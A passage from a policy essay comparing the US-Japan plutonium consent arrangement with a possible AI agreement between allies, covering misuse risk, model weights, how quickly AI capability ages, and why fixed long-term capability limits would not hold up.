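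A sceptic could object that AI is too different from plutonium for the comparison to hold. Japan's plutonium would become a weapon only if Japan decided to build one, and until then it is mostly an expense. AI chips and models are useful every day, and an ally may move from ordinary to dangerous use without any visible sign. For example, an official who asks a model to find flaws in Japanese software can use the same access to find flaws in someone else's.

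The objection is correct about timing, so an AI agreement should regulate uses and users from the first day, whereas the nuclear agreement could rely more on detecting preparations for a weapon. The objection also weakens the case for treating AI capability as merely latent. An ally that has chips and staff but no advanced model has a latent capability, because it would still need a training run, but the capability is no longer latent once the ally has the weights.

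AI capability also ages much faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and although the plutonium-241 in Japan's stock decays sooner, most of the stock will remain usable for generations, whether or not the United States suspends its consent. A chip may be uncompetitive within a few years, and a leading model within months. An ally that lost access to new American models would soon fall behind, so suspension would hurt it more as time passed.

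As an AI model ages, it gives an ally less of an advantage over competitors, but a stolen copy can remain dangerous after its commercial value has fallen. An old model that can write working cyberattacks still threatens every hospital or water company that has not fixed the flaws the model can find. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would remain just as dangerous after better models appeared.

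AI also changes too quickly for a thirty-year consent. Rokkasho in 2026 is recognisably the plant Japan listed in 1988, and 8 kg of plutonium is still a significant quantity. A limit on training that seems cautious in one year might permit a dangerous model three years later, or be so low by then that it blocks ordinary commercial work. Even the ten-year agreement with Japan would probably need new limits at every review. Officials could promise to keep the procedure and the restrictions on suspension for all ten years, but could responsibly promise a particular level of capability for only a year or two.
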